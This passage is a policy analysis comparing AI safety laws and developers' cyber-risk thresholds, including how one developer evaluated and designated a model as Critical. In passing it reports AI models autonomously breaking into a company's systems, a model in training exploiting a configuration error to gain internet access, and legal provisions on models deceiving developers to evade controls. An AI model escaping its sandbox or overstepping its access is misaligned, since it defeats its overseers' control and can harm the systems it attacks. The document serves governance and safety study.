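The EU's AI Act is more flexible about which models it covers. Its default threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. The California committee notes that regulators can also consider a model's test results and its reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert them to models that fall outside the numerical criteria.

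The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes the risks in more detail. It is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code names "cyber offence" as one of four risks that signatories must always assess for their most capable models. This is the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical systems. A model can do this by letting less skilled people carry out attacks or by increasing the damage that skilled attackers can do.

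The Code specifies no sum of money, number of deaths or rule for counting incidents. It also doesn't require the model to act alone. Each company defines its own levels of risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, and must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it goes ahead. Two companies could therefore reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models.

### The definitions compared

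| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, with RAISE and SB 315 nearly identical | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Mass casualties or at least $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | None |
| Losses counted | "Damage", without a definition | Damage to or loss of property, excluding share values | No fixed list |
| Counting rule | One cyberattack or a series | A single incident | None |
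| AI's contribution | Conducts the attack or gives precise instructions | Materially contributes to the harm | Enables attacks or makes them worse |
| Human control | Irrelevant for attacks on critical infrastructure | A cyberattack counts only without meaningful human oversight | Irrelevant |
| Main exemptions | Information reasonably available elsewhere; harm from other software to which the model added nothing material | The same two, in slightly different words; lawful federal activity | None specific to cyber offence |
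| Main duty | Assess, add safeguards and don't release at unreasonable risk | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents; Illinois adds audits | Assess, reduce the risk and proceed only if it is acceptable |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### Three attacks under each definition

The worked example gives different results depending on who directs the attack and how much damage it does.

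| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang directs the $1.2 billion attack with a model's help | Possibly | Probably not | Within cyber offence |
| An agent carries out the same attack with no human direction | Probably | Possibly | Within cyber offence |
| An agent breaks into a company and causes no loss | Not a critical harm | Not a catastrophe | Evidence of the risk |

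SB 1047 would treat the gang's three waves of attacks as one series, so splitting the attack wouldn't help the developer. The total passes $500 million if even half of the customers' and suppliers' losses count, but not if only the firms' own $300 million does. If it does pass, the result depends on whether the logistics firms are critical infrastructure and how much detail the model provided.

The same attack may not count as catastrophic under SB 53, for three reasons. People directed it, each $400 million wave may be a separate incident, and much of the loss may not be damage to property. The human direction alone takes the attack outside the cyberattack category.

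**The agent acting alone.** The attack would probably qualify under SB 1047's category for crimes with limited human oversight if lost business counts as damage, because that category doesn't require an attack on critical infrastructure. It also meets SB 53's condition about human oversight. Counting the three waves as one incident seems the better reading here, because one agent exploited one flaw under one plan and SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. That reading is less certain because legislators deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", which the developer could argue suggests that they meant something narrower and that the waves are three incidents.

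An intrusion like the Hugging Face breach would fall far below any damage threshold, but it might still require a report. SB 1047 covered incidents in which a model acted on its own, and not at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 separately covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

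If a breach began in a hacking test, people could argue at length about what the test was designed to elicit. The EU Code is simpler on this point because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Even where SB 53 doesn't require an incident report, a developer could hardly leave such a breach out of its next assessment of internal risks.

### Does SB 53 miss attacks that people direct?

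Read literally, SB 53's cyberattack category leaves out any attack that people meaningfully supervise, however much damage it does. In the GTG-1002 spying campaign, for example, people approved the model's main steps, in one case after a review of only two to ten minutes. If that counts as meaningful oversight, the category would exclude a similar campaign that destroyed $5 billion of data, but not otherwise. The law doesn't define "meaningful", "cyberattack" or "single incident".

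The other categories close little of this gap. The condition about human oversight also applies to extortion and theft, which might otherwise cover ransomware. Help with weapons counts even when people are in charge, but only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The remaining category covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The model itself has to do the evading, but in a jailbreak the user gets around the safeguards and the model follows the user's instructions. A prosecutor could still argue that a jailbroken model has escaped its developer's control. The category would fit better if the gang's model also attacked firms that the gang had told it to leave alone.

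A developer must also report the theft of a frontier model's parameters as a critical safety incident if the theft results in death or injury, no matter who directs the attack. A theft that led only to financial losses would not qualify.

This gap is odd given the reasons for the law. SB 53's opening findings mention catastrophic risks from malicious use, including AI-enabled hacking. The committee also gave the example of a model writing code for a virus. That is a form of help, and the final definition covers help with biological weapons but not with cyberattacks.

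The case for leaving out attacks that people direct is stronger as an argument about who should pay for the damage than about which risks a developer should study. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, because a developer can't foresee every misuse. Criminal law also already applies to a gang that directs an attack, while no similar law applies to an AI agent. But SB 53 doesn't make the developer pay the victims, and the gang may be in a country that won't extradite its members.

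The gap matters more after an attack than before a model's release. A model that could guide a gang through a $1.2 billion attack might well be able to carry out much of one alone, so a careful developer assessing autonomous attacks would examine many of the same skills before release. After an attack, the developer could conclude that it had nothing to report because people had been in charge. Restoring the words "or assist in" would remove most of the problem.

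### Precise rules and flexible standards

AI laws combine numerical thresholds with standards that companies, and later courts, have to interpret. A company can work out before training whether it will exceed the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But "material", "meaningful" and "unreasonable" are standards, and nobody can be sure how a court will apply them to a cyberattack that has never happened.

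Critics say that developers can't obey a rule if they can't tell what it forbids. The committee's analysis of SB 1047 quotes an example from the California Chamber of Commerce. An early version of the bill exempted models without hazardous capabilities, but developers had to claim the exemption before training a model, and they could only find out what it could do by training it. The committee agreed that this made no sense and removed the exemption.

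The final SB 1047 would still have banned releases that posed an "unreasonable risk" of a critical harm. A developer would have had to estimate how likely criminals were to use the model, how well their targets would defend themselves and how much damage would follow, so two honest companies could have disagreed about whether a risk was unreasonable.

Defenders answer that courts have long judged doctors, builders and manufacturers by whether they took reasonable care. A precise list of forbidden capabilities would also go out of date quickly, and a company could comply with it while ignoring unlisted dangers. The committee said Californians should expect, as a "bare minimum", basic risk assessments and a ban only in extreme cases.

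This defence works better for SB 53, which Anthropic supported, than for SB 1047. A company doesn't break SB 53 by releasing a model that later turns out to be dangerous. It has to say how it assesses catastrophic risks, do what it said and avoid misleading the public, and the law protects statements made reasonably and in good faith. But each company chooses its own capability thresholds, so a company with a lax framework can comply more easily than one with a strict one.

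A precise rule can still measure the wrong thing. This was essentially Newsom's objection to SB 1047's training threshold, since a smaller model might be just as dangerous. SB 53 kept the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, although the legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. The law's whistleblower provisions are broader because they define catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model, so an employee who works on such risks at a frontier developer can report dangers from one of the developer's smaller models.

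Vagueness is still a problem for incident reports. To decide whether it must report an attack its model took part in, a developer may have to judge whether the losses come from a single incident, whether they exceed $1 billion and whether anyone was meaningfully in charge. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, but losses can take much longer to estimate. UnitedHealth's estimate of its own losses nearly doubled in less than a year. New York's 72 hours start only once the developer has grounds to reasonably believe a reportable incident occurred, which is fair to the developer but could delay the report until long after other companies could have used the warning. SB 53's protection for good-faith statements doesn't cover missed reports.

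A simpler rule would require a report whenever a developer learns that its model has broken into someone else's systems without permission, however much damage it caused. The developer could establish the break-in from its own logs and the victim's account. The damage threshold would then matter only for deciding which risks to assess before release, and a rough figure is good enough for that.

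## How AI developers define dangerous cyber capability

The American laws and the EU Code of Practice let developers choose their own capability thresholds, so whether a company treats a model as dangerous depends largely on its own definitions.

### Outcome, task and uplift

A developer can define dangerous cyber capability by outcome, by task or by uplift. An outcome definition sets a damage threshold, such as an attack that costs more than $1 billion. A task definition describes something the model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network on its own. An uplift definition compares what an attacker can do with the model and without it. A capability threshold can use a task, an amount of uplift or both.

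A model can be dangerous under one of these definitions and not under another. Suppose a model can find the flaw that the gang used against the 300 logistics firms, but so can every rival model. It meets the task definition but not the uplift definition, because the gang gains nothing from having this model instead of another. A second model fails the task definition because it can't find flaws, but it gives a lot of uplift because it can manage break-ins at hundreds of firms at once, which lets two criminals do the work of twenty. Either model could play a part in $1.2 billion of damage, so an outcome definition might cover both.

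Most developers mix the approaches. OpenAI uses outcomes to choose which risks to track, then defines its cyber levels mainly by task. Google DeepMind combines uplift with outcome. Meta started from outcomes but described most of them as tasks. Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework as a "living document" in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. In version 2, OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if it meets five criteria. The route to severe harm must be plausible, the relevant capabilities must be measurable, the threat must be severe, the outcome must be "net new", and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

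OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm, in a footnote, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Three categories qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list partly because its risks didn't fit this definition.

The High level covers capabilities that significantly increase an existing danger. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI names two ways to do this:

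- automating whole operations, from start to finish, against "reasonably hardened targets";
- automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

Both follow the word "including", so a model could also reach High in some other way. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company.

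The Critical level is for a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- given tools but no human intervention, it can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, "of all severity levels", in "many hardened real-world critical systems";
- given only a high-level goal, it can devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

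At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it designated Astra as its first Critical model that September. GPT-6 Cyber became the second in November, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

### What the words leave open

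The framework doesn't say how many systems count as "many." In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the expert assessments behind the Critical rating involved one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. An earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had helped OpenAI's researchers find unknown flaws in a browser engine, a mobile operating system, a database and a kernel, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Yet The Next Web reports that OpenAI rated that model only High. The difference in ratings more likely reflects how far each model got in turning flaws into complete attacks, and how much help it needed, since the number of systems can't explain it.

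The definition is based on the number of systems a model can exploit, not the number of exploits it can develop. NDTV reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, but the kernel is one system. OpenAI's explanation of the Critical level is broader than the definition, because it describes the danger of a model that can exploit "all software".

OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical level to "hardened" ones, but OpenAI doesn't define the boundary between them. Its own summaries make the difference less clear. In a post on cyber resilience, written while it was preparing for its first High model, OpenAI described High as including working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems". In *Path to Astra*, it describes Critical as exploiting unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems". On these descriptions,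 a model at either level can find zero-days in well-defended software, and Critical differs only in involving "many" systems and no human.

**Critical systems** could mean the computers that run power stations and hospitals, or software that many organisations depend on. A browser isn't critical infrastructure, but an attacker who can take over a computer through its browser can get into many organisations that run critical infrastructure. OpenAI's evidence on Astra fits the second meaning better, because a browser test provides much less evidence about attacks on industrial controllers, which run different software and may not be reachable from the internet.

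A flaw is presumably "operationally relevant" if an attacker could use it in a real operation. That depends on the flaw, who runs the software, and whether they have patched it. A ten-year-old vulnerability in a hospital's remote-access system could matter more than a zero-day in a program that nobody uses. Testing a model only on new flaws could therefore miss much of what a criminal would find useful.

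In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paraphrases "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy. People approved only the main steps of the GTG-1002 spying campaign, so it would not meet the original wording but might meet the paraphrase.

The phrase "of all severity levels" is also odd. Security teams grade flaws by how much harm they allow, so taken literally, the definition requires a model to exploit trivial flaws as well as serious ones. OpenAI probably means that the exploits must include the most serious kind.

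*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, called the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". Its more important objection was that High requires automation, although a model might greatly strengthen human hackers long before it could replace them. OpenAI's post on cyber resilience partly answers this by also counting models as High if they "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. But the framework defines High by automation, so a model could meet one test and not the other.

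### Two damage figures and one test

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the EU AI Act. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. Its definition doesn't mention serious injuries, which SB 53 also counts toward the 50, but its list of harms isn't exhaustive.

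The two documents therefore describe very different levels of harm. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's damage figure is at least 200 times the other document's. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people, its casualty figure is at least 40 times as high. No known cyberattack has caused close to $200 billion in damage. NotPetya is usually estimated to have caused $10 billion, which is ten times the lower figure and a twentieth of the higher one.

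When OpenAI (2026) announced its newer governance document, it called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI notes in the governance document that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, but the two documents' cyber tests are almost the same. Of the governance document's three tiers, Tier 3 repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical definition nearly word for word, and Tier 2 repeats the High definition but adds the condition that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Tier 1 covers models that match publicly available resources or give material technical help with known methods of attack.

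A model could contribute to $1 billion of damage without reaching the top tier. The logistics gang needed one zero-day in one program to do $1.2 billion of damage. A model that found it might reach Tier 2 without reaching Tier 3, which involves "many" systems. Even a Tier 1 model may be enough, because NotPetya spread partly with EternalBlue, which had been public for two months, and OpenAI's examples for Tier 1 include help with coordinated campaigns against several organisations. A company that wants to prevent losses of $1 billion therefore needs to take strong precautions before its models reach Tier 3.

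OpenAI can still defend using one capability test for both figures. Breaking into 200 companies doesn't obviously take different skills from breaking into one and causing $1 billion in damage, and the damage depends heavily on the target and the attacker's aims. A tester therefore probably couldn't reliably distinguish a model that could cause $1 billion in damage from one that could cause $200 billion, but OpenAI would have to judge its safeguards separately for each figure.

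Suppose that, with safeguards in place, the chance of an attack causing at least $200 billion in damage with a model's help is 1 in 10,000 per year, and that an attack twice as large is half as likely. The chance of an attack above $1 billion is then 200 times higher, or 1 in 50. A company might reasonably accept the first risk and reject the second. When OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", it was using the definition of severe harm in its Preparedness Framework, which is set at the higher damage figure. The statement therefore doesn't establish whether the risk of a $1 billion attack is acceptable.

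### The promise to halt development

In Version 2, OpenAI also made the unusually strong commitment to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It had not specified them as of April 2025, when it had no such models and expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level.

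Astra arrived before the update. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced a pause covering only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run and many Astra workloads, but others were going ahead. It restarted the large run on 28 August, designated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

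OpenAI slowed Astra's development but didn't halt all of it. It attributed the two-week pause to the need to secure its training systems after the Hugging Face breach, not to the commitment in the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, which is milder than the framework's own wording.

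OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, because the commitment required a halt only until OpenAI had *specified* a standard, and it had introduced much stricter controls by the time it formally designated Astra as Critical. These included isolated test environments, encryption of the model's parameters and monitoring of every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that workloads that did not comply stayed paused until they did.

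This reading is plausible, but it makes the promise weak. If a company can avoid a halt by writing new rules while work continues, "halt" means little more than "add safeguards". Outsiders also couldn't check whether the new controls met a Critical standard, because OpenAI had described the controls in blog posts but had not yet revised its framework. A clearer commitment would have required OpenAI to publish the standard first and train the model further only after meeting it.

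An incident, not a capability threshold, led to a later and broader pause. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's disclosures.

### The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document dating mostly from 2023, although the current cyber levels come from the April 2025 version.

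OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a process that depends less on a single threshold. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Critical level remains, however. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian report on the November model, explains its Critical rating in the same terms as the 2025 definition.

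OpenAI has since proposed a quite different kind of limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want the industry to agree on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text, but other tests would also be used.

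This could be useful as a general warning, but it can't replace a cyber threshold. Two models can predict text equally well but differ greatly in hacking skill if only one had special training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because those values come from its internal code.

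### Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, contains four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and one concerns AI that automates research. Cyberattacks have no separate threshold, even after the GTG-1002 campaign.

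Anthropic gives a general reason, which is that it wants the policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It covers the narrower definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, and the one for SB 53 does divide cyber capability into tiers. NotPetya illustrates the difference, because it did far more than $1 billion of damage but didn't destabilise the world.

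Some arguments support leaving cyberattacks out. Victims can usually recover from them, as Maersk did when it rebuilt its computers in ten days, whereas nobody can recall a released biological virus. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that people would probably misuse a model on a small scale first, and that a developer that keeps the model on its own servers could notice and withdraw it before anyone did something much worse.

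That argument fails if someone steals the model's parameters, since a developer can't withdraw a copy on a thief's computer. It also assumes that attacks grow slowly enough for someone to react. Hugging Face needed outside help to learn that the models that broke into it were OpenAI's. Malware that spreads by itself can do most of its damage before anyone traces it to an account.

The separate compliance framework addresses part of the criticism. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow it, so its cyber tiers may bind the company more firmly than a threshold in a voluntary policy would. For each of the four thresholds in its main policy, Anthropic lists its own plans and the protections it thinks every developer should have. The policy makes no such industry-wide recommendations for a model that can break into well-defended systems, even though Anthropic's reason for separating its plans from its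 recommendations is that safety depends on what all developers do.

Anthropic can still act without a threshold. When it revised the policy in April 2026, it made clear that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). InfoCom reports that Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and that Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. But a company's freedom to pause gives outsiders no standard for judging whether it should have paused.

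Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons suggests how it could write one for cyberattacks. The threshold asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes explain the vague terms:

- a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates;
- "otherwise" means, for example, with only the best AI models of 2023;
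- a small number means, for example, hundreds of people.

In a cyber version, evaluators could test whether a criminal group with a stated budget could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of the few hundred best exploit developers. They would still disagree about borderline cases, but they would know which attacker, tools and skill level to compare.

### Rivals' behaviour as a reason to relax

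Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful companies stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The Preparedness Framework has a narrower provision. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if it has rigorously confirmed this and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

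This makes uplift a factor in a system that OpenAI otherwise defines by task. The model's capability level stays the same, but the safeguards it needs depend on what attackers can get elsewhere. The conditions help prevent a race to the bottom, but one could still happen if several companies each keep their standards slightly above those of a careless rival that keeps lowering its own.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

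Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to a model that gives enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, and additional expected harm is the increase due to the model. In the logistics example, a gang's expected damage per attempt was $40 million without the model and $480 million with it, if the model also let the gang reach more firms. The additional expected harm is $440 million for one gang, or $1.32 billion if three gangs each try once.

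Google DeepMind's definition has the advantage of including the number of attackers, which a task definition ignores. But the company doesn't put a figure on "severe", and no laboratory test can measure how many gangs will try. An earlier version, from February 2025, was easier to test. It set the threshold at a tenfold or greater reduction in the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack, which an evaluator could estimate by timing teams with and without the model. The newer wording describes the danger better, but it leaves much more to the company's judgement.

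OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework as one source of its five criteria. In the February 2025 version, Meta started with catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the scenarios that could produce them. One cyber outcome was a break-in, automated from start to finish, at a company whose network followed best security practice. Another was the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders could patch them. Meta calls these outcomes, but they describe tasks, since neither specifies an amount of damage.

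Meta's third scenario was widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. This is closer to an actual outcome, and it covers the many small crimes that most definitions of a cyberattack leave out. Meta then used uplift to decide how to treat a model. If the model would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios, Meta would stop development. If it gave significant help without making the scenario possible, Meta would not release it. The word "uniquely" makes the higher level very hard to reach, because if a rival had an equally capable model, neither model would be unique.

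### The definitions compared

| Developer and document | How it defines the danger | Main cyber threshold | Damage figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Task, with the risks chosen by outcome | Critical: zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies from a general goal, without human help | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
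| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Task, with some uplift at Tier 2 | Tier 3: almost the same as Critical | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | None for cyberattacks | None | None; "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning |
| Anthropic, compliance framework for SB 53 | Cyber tiers | Separate from the main policy | The law's 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
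| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Uplift and outcome | Enough uplift for additional expected harm at severe scale | "Severe", without a number |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Outcomes, mostly written as tasks, with uplift setting the level | Automated break-ins, automated use of zero-days, or large-scale fraud | No fixed sum |

### The case for each approach

The best argument for task definitions is that a developer can apply them without predicting how many criminals will use the model or what other developers will do. If the definition names the software, the defences and the amount of human help, a second evaluator can repeat the test. A task threshold also still applies when a competitor releases an equally dangerous model. OpenAI's levels lose some of these advantages because they don't define "many" or "hardened", but OpenAI could fix this by publishing a list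 of systems and how many of them a model has to break.

Uplift definitions are better for deciding about a particular release, because they measure what that release would change. They also cover models that make human attackers much more effective without replacing them, which a definition based on automation can miss. Uplift matters most for weaker attackers. A model that lets a two-person gang do what only a state agency could do before increases the danger, even if it can't complete an attack alone. The comparison must use a stated baseline, which can take only a few words, as in Anthropic's footnotes on biological weapons.

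Outcome definitions state the harm that the other two kinds of definition are meant to prevent. Without a figure for that harm, a developer can't explain why ten zero-days should trigger safeguards and nine should not. An outcome definition also covers attack methods that nobody thought to put on a list of tasks. Fraud against four million people requires no zero-days, for example, and NotPetya used an exploit that was already public.

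A developer should therefore first choose and publish the amount of harm it is concerned about, then select tasks that a model could plausibly use to cause that much harm, and measure uplift when deciding on a release. OpenAI already does part of this, but it uses the same Critical-level task for $1 billion in harm and for hundreds of billions. Attackers have caused more than $1 billion in harm with far less capability than the Critical level describes, so the $1 billion threshold should use an easier task.

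## How tests are used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold

To apply a definition such as OpenAI's Critical level, a developer has to choose tests and decide which results mean a model has crossed the threshold. The tests range from short puzzles that a computer can mark to attacks on real software that take days and need expert supervision.

### Five kinds of evidence

The simplest test is a puzzle that security researchers call "capture the flag". The tester hides a piece of text in a small system with a weakness, and the model scores by retrieving the text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Puzzles make it easy to compare many models, but each one isolates a particular skill. Ghanem (2025) criticised them in *Cyber Range Design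 at UK AISI* as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing how defenders monitor systems.

Puzzles also go out of date quickly. No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

An exploit benchmark gives the model a description of a real software flaw and tests whether it can write a working exploit. ExploitGym, for example, has 869 challenges drawn from ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). Because the model doesn't have to discover the flaw itself, a high score is good evidence that it can exploit flaws but much weaker evidence that it can find them.

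A cyber range tests whether a model can link many steps. The model has to explore a simulated network, gain access rights and move between machines, and one early mistake can stop it from reaching the end.

In an expert-led laboratory trial, specialists have a model search current software for usable flaws. Nobody knows beforehand whether there are any, so the model can't have memorised the answer. But a failure is harder to interpret, because there may have been nothing to find. These trials are slow, so a developer can usually run only a few.

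Observed misuse is the only kind of evidence that involves real victims and defenders. The Hugging Face breach, for example, showed that OpenAI's models could get into a working company's systems. But this evidence comes too late to prevent the attack, and it covers only attacks that somebody detected and traced to a model. Testing a real system with its owner's permission provides evidence before an attack. AISI reports that in one such experiment, a model used less than £150 worth of tokens (the units of text a model processes) to find a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

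### How OpenAI reached its decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of evaluations and some expert assessments, and was still running benchmarks.

Astra then got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI explains in Astra's system card that the model receives the source code, a short description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it. It earns marks for 16 stages of progress and gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running code of its own choice. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

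A model can get a perfect score even if some of its attempts fail. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, the model would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>) of succeeding at least once in five attempts at a given flaw, and about a 27% chance of a perfect score on all 41 flaws.

OpenAI was more worried that Astra had already seen the answers, because published analyses of known flaws can end up in a model's training data. This problem is called contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one from memory and exploited that instead. OpenAI concluded that contamination might have inflated the score.

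It therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that Astra achieved full exploits much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test. This largely answers the worry about contamination, because Astra can't have memorised flaws that nobody had published. But the set is small and covers only one browser engine.

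Next, OpenAI's experts gave Astra two real targets, a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra had the source code for both, access to the web and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could step in for safety and to check results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws and turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

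OpenAI also hired Irregular, a security company, to help with the evaluation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found a previously unknown flaw in the latest version of a widely used database. But it solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one browser challenge, the testers had switched off a layer of protection, so Astra's exploit would not have taken over an ordinary browser by itself.

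On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical.

### The evidence compared with the definition

A model has to meet only one of the two conditions for Critical. OpenAI didn't match the evidence to either condition when it announced the designation, so the table does this phrase by phrase.

| Words in the definition | Evidence in September 2026 | What OpenAI had to judge |
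|---|---|---|
| **First condition:** "functional zero-day exploits" | Working exploits for the browser, the operating system and other products | Very little, since others can check whether an exploit works |
| "of all severity levels" | Several serious exploits | Whether serious exploits imply the ability to produce lesser ones |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Two expert-led successes; no success on Irregular's fully hardened targets | How many are "many", how much protection is enough and which systems are critical |
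| "without human intervention" | Experts gave no technical help, but noticed that the browser was the wrong version and set a new task | Whether this counts as intervention |
| **Second condition:** "end-to-end novel strategies" | Astra completed 9 of Irregular's 10 long attack scenarios at least once | Whether its strategies were new |
| "against hardened targets" | The browser and the operating system, each attacked separately | Whether a single program is enough of a target |
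| "only a high level desired goal" | The expert-led trials began with a goal and no plan | How general the goal has to be |

Astra clearly met the first condition, since it could develop zero-day exploits largely on its own. It was much less certain that Astra met the second, which required doing so for "many" hardened systems, and Irregular's results suggest that it didn't. Those results don't directly contradict OpenAI's, because the two groups used different targets and may have defined "hardened" differently.

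Help Net Security reports that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber only High, although its researchers used the model to find two V8 flaws that someone could combine to get past one of the browser's protections. The researchers used it as a tool, whereas Astra had to choose its own line of research.

OpenAI's designation of Astra was sensible, given how much harm a mistaken "High" could have allowed. But whether Astra literally met the definition depended heavily on how OpenAI interpreted "many" and "hardened".

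### GPT-6 Cyber

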